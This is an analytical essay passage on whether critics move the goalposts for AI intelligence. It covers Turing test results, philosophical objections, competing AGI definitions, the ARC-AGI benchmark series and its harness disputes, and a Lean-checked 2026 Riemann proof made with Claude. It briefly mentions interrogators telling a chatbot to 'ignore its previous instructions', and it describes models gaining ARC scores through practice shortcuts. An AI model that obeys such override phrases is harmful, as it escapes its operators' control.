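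The interrogators' questions explain some of this. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it did not know something any AI should know, the same kind of cue as Turing's wrong sum. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be. Jones and Bergen concluded that the game tests how humanlike a witness seems, and intelligence only indirectly.

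They also considered whether the credit should go to whoever wrote the persona, and thought not, because engineers could train a model to behave that way without a prompt. This seems right, and nobody denied Deep Blue credit for its victory because engineers had adjusted its evaluation function by hand. The terms of the test are a better target for criticism, since Turing never said whether the interrogators should be experts, and five minutes is short. Longer games with expert interrogators could give a different result, and a critic who had always asked for them would still be defending an old criterion.

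### Objections older than the success

Some people rejected the test long before any machine could pass it. Turing quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in 1949 demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks either, since we can't feel other people's emotions.

John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980, and his later verdict on Deep Blue came from the same theory. In the argument, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person inside matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker, but the person in the room understands none of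 it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does nothing more than this person does, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good its answers.

The usual reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand a word. His opponents say that the memorized rules might then form a second mind that the person is unaware of. The two sides disagree about whether a system can understand something that the person operating it does not, and a chatbot's win in a five-minute conversation has no bearing on that.

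Searle's position is consistent, but it also limits the evidence skeptics can use. If no conversation can show that a program understands, then none can show that it doesn't, so someone who relies on the Chinese room can't also cite a chatbot's silly mistakes as evidence that it lacks understanding.

Ned Block, another American philosopher, raised a different objection in 1981. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them all in a machine. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass the test, but Block thought that the only intelligence was the programmers'. Nobody could build such a machine, because even if an interrogator had just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, four turns would require a trillion branches, and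 real conversations offer far more choices. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he wanted to prove that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers.

Unlike Searle's argument, Block's leaves a question researchers can investigate, namely how a particular machine works inside. Block's argument doesn't settle the case of language models, which reply to sentences nobody stored in advance. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment on Daily Nous, argued that these models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. His argument assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

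Searle and Block did not move the goalposts, since both had said decades earlier that a machine passing the Turing test would not persuade them. People who repeated their arguments in 2025 were not moving the goalposts either, unless they had once accepted the test.

### Who dropped the test?

The accusation of moving the goalposts applies to people who treated the Turing test as decisive and abandoned it once language models became fluent, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Scientific American remarked in November 2025 that GPT-4.5's success on the test "barely made the news", but named nobody who had accepted the test and later gave it up. Sparse coverage is weak evidence that anyone did, because journalists may ignore a result for many reasons. By then, for example, millions of people had chatted with such programs themselves.

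*Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by roboticists at Brown University, comes closer to a named example of skeptics moving the goalposts. It grants that language models have "by many measures" passed the Turing test, and mentions that ChatGPT writes sonnets on demand, which the witness in Turing's sample dialogue declines to do. It then asks whether that makes ChatGPT intelligent. Asking this is a retreat only if the roboticists had once said that passing would be enough. Without such a statement from a named person, the claim that skeptics abandoned the test describes a change in the general mood.

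### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026, by contrast, the scholars Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen used the standard of the Turing test to argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in Nature. Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment.

They began with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Then they removed requirements that no person meets. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass humans. They sorted the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the level of the Turing test. The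 second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

This argument repeats Papert's complaint about the superhuman human, and it rebuts some objections. People have false memories, so making things up doesn't prove that a model lacks intelligence. Neither does being unable to move, since the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world mostly through text and synthesized speech.

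Other replies in the article are weaker. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls it "anthropocentric bias" when critics mention acting with a body, which humans can also do. Hawking is also a poor example of a mind without a body, since he had a body and had grown up using it. For readers who thought general intelligence requires an agent with its own goals, the article offered the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. This example shows that we might call such a thing intelligent, but not that it could do almost everything a human mind can.

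The deeper disagreement is over what applying the same standard means. Chen and his coauthors say that we infer intelligence in other people from their behavior and should do so with machines. Maudlin replied that we also know other people have human brains and aren't cheating with a phone. He suggested that if shops began to sell convincing imitation fruit, a quick look would no longer show whether something had grown on a tree. In terms of the earlier probability example, hardly anything except intelligence makes a person converse well, but a machine trained on a vast amount of human writing may be able to do it another way. The same behavior can then support different conclusions about a person and a machine without any prejudice. But a skeptic who argues this has to say where the machine's method would fail, as Clever Hans failed when he could not see his owner.

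In a short reply in Nature and a longer version online, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus dispute the claim that AGI has arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* compares language models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, without any general grasp of what they were doing. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people hesitated and the models answered confidently. They also report that medical models became unstable after minor changes to their inputs.

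These claims could turn out false, which makes the reply much better than a bare assertion that the machines only calculate. They also go out of date quickly. The authors wrote early in 2026 that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work. By September, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, a model it said could carry out long jobs on a computer largely by itself.

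Their economic evidence is also in tension with their complaint that some people have redefined AGI in economic instead of cognitive terms. They cite small expected productivity gains as a sign that general intelligence is missing, but by that reasoning large gains would have to count as evidence for it.

### Three earlier definitions

The main charge in the reply is that claims like Chen's lower the bar by "redefining what AGI has historically meant". Its chief witness is a 2007 paper by Shane Legg, later a cofounder of Google DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned this into a formula:

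Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any task or world a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An environment that takes 2 bits to describe has a weight of 1/4, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, so failing in the first lowers Υ 256 times as much. A system that solves intricate problems but fails at simple ones would have a much lower Υ if its failures fell in environments with short descriptions.

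The formula rewards breadth, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, but it supports their argument less than they suggest. It gives a score but no threshold for "human" or "AGI", and nobody can calculate that score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. A more serious problem for their argument is that the formula considers only what an agent achieves, so Block's conversation machine would get the same score as a thinking being that gave the same answers. The reply devotes a whole section to the limits of definitions based on behavior, yet the historical definition it relies on is also based on behavior.

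The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be autonomous and to outperform people economically, is easier to apply. Chen and his coauthors exclude autonomy and profitability from their definition of intelligence, so a model could meet their definition but not the charter's. The models they discussed did not act without a user's request.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 coauthors, including Marcus, proposed a third definition, which requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. They measured this using a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into separate abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes the profile they found as "jagged", strong where knowledge matters and very weak in basics such as storing long-term memories. The paper then tests a claim much like Chen's, that models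 outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definitions. The claim was enough to confirm that AGI had arrived under only one family, which counts performance on tasks. It was not enough under three others, and the result under the economic family could not be determined without evidence of machines actually replacing workers. These results are one researcher's scoring of evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they reveal little about later models, but they show how much the verdict depends on the definition.

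Chen and his coauthors did lower the bar for AGI, by accepting impressive results on many tasks as a sign of competence at nearly all of them. Their critics are wrong about how they lowered it, because their definition, "almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do", is demanding, about as strict as that of Hendrycks. It would be unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts, because the earlier standards quoted against them come from other people. They also had no single historical meaning to abandon, since researchers had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades earlier.

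### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Company leaders made bolder claims with less argument. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman earlier in 2026 that machines had already achieved AGI. R&D World reports that he defined AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In September he posted only "AGI has arrived", with no definition.

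He was responding to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He later wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

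Brockman had given a clearer standard only months before, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come within a couple of years, with AI able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists OpenAI's own scores for Astra as 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 percent on a test of automating office work in several steps. Such tests may be harder than ordinary work, and people might not score 100 percent either, but these scores still fall short of Brockman's standard. They also do not show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, as the charter requires. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, which suggests that the company was more careful than its president.

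Within hours, Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He then listed ten requirements of his own and said Astra met one or two. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write the 2025 definition but was now using ten conditions from a bet, some of which sound more like superintelligence.

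This accusation is better than most because it names a person and two criteria. But it gives no evidence that Astra had met the 2025 definition, and unless it had, Marcus had no embarrassing success to explain away. If he made the bet before Astra appeared, he also didn't invent its conditions in response to Astra. Critics can still fault him for keeping two standards and using the harder one when it suits him. He could answer them by saying which standard an AI would have to meet for him to concede.

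### What a company gains by moving the bar

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified that it had built AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to want a low standard for AGI and Microsoft a reason to want a high one, which is presumably why they left the decision to a panel.

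The arrangement did not last long. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the industry, compared two of OpenAI's statements. On February 27 OpenAI said the contractual definition of AGI was "unchanged", but on April 27 it said the payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and so did the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026).

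Brockman could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era in September without ending any payments or facing any panel. He can't have been trying to escape the contract, since it was already gone. OpenAI still stood to gain publicity, and Siegler thinks Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. Huang's company sells the chips that such models run on.

Commercial incentives can also raise the bar for AGI. A company that raises capital to build AGI has a reason to say that the work isn't finished. Chen and his coauthors blame commerce for raising the bar, because business leaders want perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody expects of an ordinary person. Quattrociocchi and his coauthors blame commercial incentives for weakening the term. Both can be right, since investors and customers want to hear different things, but a motive for making a claim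 doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Which way the bar moved

The standard for AGI has moved both up and down because it consists of several requirements that people can raise or lower separately. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is not a single quantity, and that machines combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways no familiar scale can measure.

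Physical tasks have dropped out of the definition of AGI. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The coffee test, proposed later, would require a machine to make coffee in a stranger's house. Gubrud's 1997 definition covered industrial and military work. The definition that Chen and his coauthors adopted covers only cognitive tasks. This favors programs that run in data centers, although it also fits an older idea of intelligence as mental.

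The level of ability required to count as AGI rose. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could attempt tasks nobody had trained them for. He thinks many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so it can't be a condition of human-level intelligence, though it may be a reasonable hope for a machine.

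In the best-documented case of one person changing a standard, Brockman lowered his. He described an ability, his company's own figures fell short of it, and he announced the new era anyway. He gave up the standard before anyone had met it, so this isn't moving the goalposts in the strict sense. But it protects a claim just as well, because nobody can refute the arrival of a "spiritual concept". The case that skeptics raised the bar on conversation rests mostly on unnamed people. This may be partly because companies put their definitions into charters and contracts, while few skeptics wrote down what would change their minds.

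## ARC-AGI, a test that is replaced each time it is solved

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote down what would impress him. In 2019 he published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that most people could solve and the programs of the time mostly could not. When AI systems learned to solve them, he and his colleagues released a second set and then a third. Chollet had said from the start that the test would need improving, and his organization has also said when it would stop replacing it, so the new sets are less a case of moving the goalposts than they appear.

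### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skillful is the more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

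Chollet used this definition to answer the complaint about the AI effect. He quoted McCorduck's line about the chorus of critics and replied that the complaint rests on the assumption that machines acquire skills the way people do. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability that also applies to other tasks. A chess program gets its skill from its engineers, so its play demonstrates their intelligence. In his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task consists of learning many new tasks.

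Teachers apply the same reason to a student who has memorized the answers to an exam, so it does not depend on wanting machines to fail. If a machine learned new tasks as efficiently as people do, Chollet could not dismiss it the way he dismissed Deep Blue. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet did not claim to have found the "one true" definition.

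He also proposed a measure of how far a task goes beyond what practice prepares a system for, which he called generalization difficulty:

GD = H(S | P) / H(S).

Here P is the shortest program that does as well as possible during practice, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the real test. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given P. Suppose S takes 1,000 bits. If producing S from P takes only 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.1, and a system can succeed largely by repeating what it practiced. If it takes 900 bits, the difficulty is 0.9. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score. Chollet admitted that he had not estimated the difficulty of his own puzzles.

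### What a puzzle asks of the solver

Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output, and then one more input without its output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, with no text to explain it, and draw the missing grid. This means choosing the grid's size and getting every cell right, with three attempts in the original version. In one puzzle, the input shows a diagonal line heading toward a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues until it touches the obstacle, then rebounds in a new direction.

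In other puzzles, the solver must complete a symmetrical pattern, remove stray dots from a picture or find the shape that appears most often. Chollet restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or soon after, such as the idea that hidden objects still exist. The puzzles contain no words and no facts about the world. He made 1,000 of them, each with its own rule, and kept 200 secret so that developers could not solve them first and program in the answers.

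### Version 1 and its shortcuts

Chollet wrote that a program that matched people on the puzzles would let anyone teach a computer, from a handful of examples, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level reasoning. He called this claim "highly speculative" and compared it with the failed hope that work on chess would produce general abilities. He wrote that his claim might prove wrong if the puzzles had "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

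Progress was slow at first. A 2020 competition attracted 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 55.5 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version. Soon afterward, Chollet's organization tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* reported that o3 scored 87.5 percent on the "semi-private" puzzles. These puzzles are unpublished, but companies' servers receive them during testing.

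By 2019 standards that was close to a solution, but Chollet's side concluded less from it than he had promised. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit he started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models such as o3 had begun to show "non-zero fluid intelligence". This means that they had some ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which is a much weaker claim than saying they had reached human level.

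The foundation's explanation is that later models took the kind of shortcut Chollet had worried about. A company can ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle will probably resemble something the model has practiced. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's data files use those codes, but the testers had not mentioned ARC or its codes.

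The color codes show that Gemini had encountered ARC puzzles before, but not that it would have failed without that practice. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) offers better evidence of what such practice can do. The company trained a very small model on only ARC data. Training and testing together took about four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76 percent of version 1's public evaluation puzzles but only about 17 percent of version 2's. The company reported these figures itself, and anyone can download the puzzles. If the figures are right, a system that can do nothing else can do well on version 1, as Deep Blue did at chess. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that draws the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

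Chollet therefore had a good reason to stop relying on version 1, and he had stated it before anyone scored well. But the foundation also credits the first two versions with detecting the first models that could really reason. Both claims can be true only if some high scores came from reasoning and others from practice, and the foundation has not said how to tell them apart.

### Version 2

ARC Prize released version 2 on March 24, 2025. The format stayed the same, but a puzzle could now require several rules at once or use a shape as a symbol for something else. People needed about five minutes for an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in version 1. ARC Prize (2025) reported at launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle, while language models without a reasoning stage scored zero and reasoning models scored in the single digits. ARC Prize wanted version 2 to expose gaps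 that larger models alone would not close.

The best models scored about 3 percent on version 2 in May 2025 and over 90 percent in July 2026. Scores in the public competition rose much more slowly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the winning score as 24 percent. That entry used a small model with limited computing power, so we can't infer much from its score about what the largest companies could do, or from their 90 percent about what a system like that could do.

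| Version | Released | What the solver must do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2019 | Find one rule from a few examples | About 20%, 2020 competition | 87.5%, o3 preview, late 2024 |
| 2 | March 2025 | Combine several rules | About 3%, May 2025 | Over 90%, July 2026 |
| 3 | March 2026 | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5%, at launch | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

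Version 1 lasted five years, version 2 about sixteen months and version 3 a little over five months. Maginative reported that work on version 3 was under way before version 2 came out, so the foundation did not create version 3 because version 2 was failing.

### Version 3 and the human baseline

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions. It has to press keys or click on cells, see what changes, guess the goal and then reach it, through levels that get harder. In 2019, Chollet had listed the fixed question-and-answer format as a weakness and suggested a similar interactive test that would score solvers by how much feedback they needed.

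If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best launch score of 0.37 percent. The human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. The foundation soon switched to a player nearer the middle, which made the standard easier for AI to meet, and its revised paper lists a best score of 0.5 percent.

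The foundation announced that humans could solve 100 percent of the games while AI scored below 1 percent, but these figures measure different things. The first means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The second is an efficiency score, and most people would not get 100 percent on that either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the average is surely below 100 percent, because slow play and unfinished levels reduce it. Setting the foundation's two figures side by side compares AI with a person who never fails, a comparison Papert would have recognized. AI was still far behind real people in March, but by less than the announcement implied.

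### The dispute over the harness

Scores on version 3 depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. The foundation at first used a very plain harness for its official results because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of the harness's builders. In the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

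OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the plain harness severely limited its models' performance. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

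Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allowed general settings that any customer can use. Five weeks later the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own system for preserving reasoning. With that system, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none, so on these games its memory mattered more than how long it reasoned before a move.

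Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage had done so, and gives 62.7 percent against 7.8 as the fair comparison. That is right for comparing models. For comparing Astra with people, 99.9 seems fairer to me than 62.7, because the human testers kept their memories from one move to the next.

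ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and by that measure Astra had not finished the test.

Strands Agents, which makes harness software, later said that its product had raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from an official 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. This claim is harder to assess because the foundation has shown that a harness can score 100 percent on the public games just by replaying human moves. A company's own figure therefore means little unless it comes from games its engineers have never seen.

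### "Summits and Goalposts"

gus1365199 uses ARC-AGI as the main example of legitimate revision and argues that even a fourth version would not move the goalposts. Chollet began with a positive theory of what intelligence is, and each version names particular abilities and a way to detect them. For version 3 these are exploring, modeling, setting goals and planning. A machine can therefore turn out to have them, just as astronomers could point a telescope at the place where Neptune ought to be.

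The essay cited scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, two models that ARC Prize had analyzed on May 1, 2026. Opus 5 reached 30 percent before the end of July, and Astra followed in September. These results made the essay's figures outdated but did not undermine its argument, which requires only that machines could pass the test. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. With OpenAI's memory system, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and ARC Prize reported in the same post as the scores that its hypothesis had failed.

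The comparison with Neptune is too generous, however, because a new test is more like the telescope used to check the prediction than the planet it found. Chollet's theory would make a comparable prediction if it said that systems with high ARC scores will also learn unfamiliar work quickly outside the test, and that systems with low scores won't. He wrote in 2019 that nobody had established this. The foundation says that version 1 picked out reasoning models before they became useful for programming. That is encouraging, but the foundation made the connection only after they had become useful.

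The essay also calls each new test a "probably false" summit, which concedes too much. The probability rule that applies to any skeptic implies that someone who expects to learn little from a pass must also learn little from a failure. The scores below 1 percent would then have been little evidence that the models lacked anything important. Launch scores are also weak evidence because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a low score partly reflects how it chose the tasks.

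### When the series would end

The foundation writes that the gap it measures is "definitionally a moving target", and it does not expect any single version to settle whether a machine has reached AGI. A machine could still pass eventually, although replacing each solved version makes that seem impossible. In ARC Prize's *a North Star for AGI* (2025), Knoop and Chollet said that future versions would aim to shrink the gap in basic human abilities toward zero. TBPN Digest (2026), summarizing an interview from the launch of version 3, gives the resulting stopping rule, that the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test.

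So a series with no planned last test can still end if its makers try to build another and fail. The rule also makes a claim of AGI easy to refute, since one task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for the machine would be enough. The claim that AGI has not arrived is much harder to refute, because a skeptic who can't find such a task can always say that nobody has looked hard enough. ARC Prize could make that claim refutable by announcing how long it will search and how many candidate tasks it will try before it concedes. It could also publish the share of tasks easy for people that the best models already solve. It tested 414 candidate games on people for version 3 and kept 135, so it has the means to do this.

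ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with the rule. It says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and its definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Games with fixed rules and definite endings cover a small part of that. But ARC Prize had also presented its leaderboard as a guide to how close models are to human-level intelligence, so a high score had to be some evidence of progress. It accepted this, calling the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Knoop said only that evidence for AGI was still lacking.

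According to TBPN Digest, work on a fourth version had begun by March 2026 and a fifth was planned. In September ARC Prize gave no name or date for the next test, but said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. These abilities may be worth measuring, but most people are not inventors and hardly anyone can improve an AI system, so failing such a test would not show that AI struggles with something people find easy. If ARC Prize can find no task that is easy for people and hard for AI, then under its own rule it should stop and declare AGI.

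## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the meaning of "proof"

Most people find ARC-AGI tasks easy, whereas mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Independent checkers confirmed it within a day, although nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it. Some critics replied that a derivation nobody understands is not a proof. Philosophers have argued about that condition since the 1970s, so it was not invented for this case. Meanwhile, a prominent warner said that people had long ago named solving this problem as a sign of dangerous AI.

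### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, which can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25 percent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 percent of those up to a million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

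The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function. The function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. If the real part is greater than 1, the function's value is 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and a standard method extends it to other numbers. Each zero, where the function equals zero, adds a ripple to the error in the prime estimate, and the zero's real part determines how fast the ripple grows. The hypothesis, as International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains it, is that every zero is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long assumed it was true and had proved many theorems that depend on it.

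### Claude's part in the work

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his website, with a link to computer code. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument uses a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and warned that his summary of Claude's contributions "might make zero sense".

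*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest shows that a certain sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly x^0.5 on some very long stretches of numbers. The second uses this bound to rule out zeros of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would force the sum up to about x^0.6 somewhere on such a stretch. When x is ten billion, that is about a million, but the first stage allows only about 100,000. The third stage uses a symmetry that Riemann already knew. The zeros that matter come in pairs, at equal distances on either side of 1/2, so ruling out those on the right also rules out those on the left.

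The work took about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". A skeptic can fairly ask what Claude could have done alone or with a less expert partner, since the proof doesn't show this.

The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had an obvious interest in a sensational result. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied that this interest explained it. He had released the code, so others could check the mathematics without relying on his word.

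### Checking 17 million lines

The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which every step follows from earlier ones by explicit rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Claude could have made thousands of mistakes while writing the proof without weakening the result, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever proposes a step.

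Lean cannot confirm that the theorem stated in a file is the famous problem and not an easier one. In this case, other people had written the statement. Well before anyone had a proof, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they had added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

The Lean and Mathlib communities also used criteria published before the announcement. In a joint statement on November 21, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they certified the proof against four criteria from a November 12 blog post: the theorem must be stated correctly, the code must compile, the code must prove exactly that theorem, and proof checkers must accept the result. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's,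 and several checkers accepted the file. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking it the next day, and the software found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

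Few cases in this dispute have such clear answers to the first two of the four questions. Other people had set both the theorem and the checklist in advance, and the proof established the theorem and met the checklist.

### Nielsen's claimed refutation

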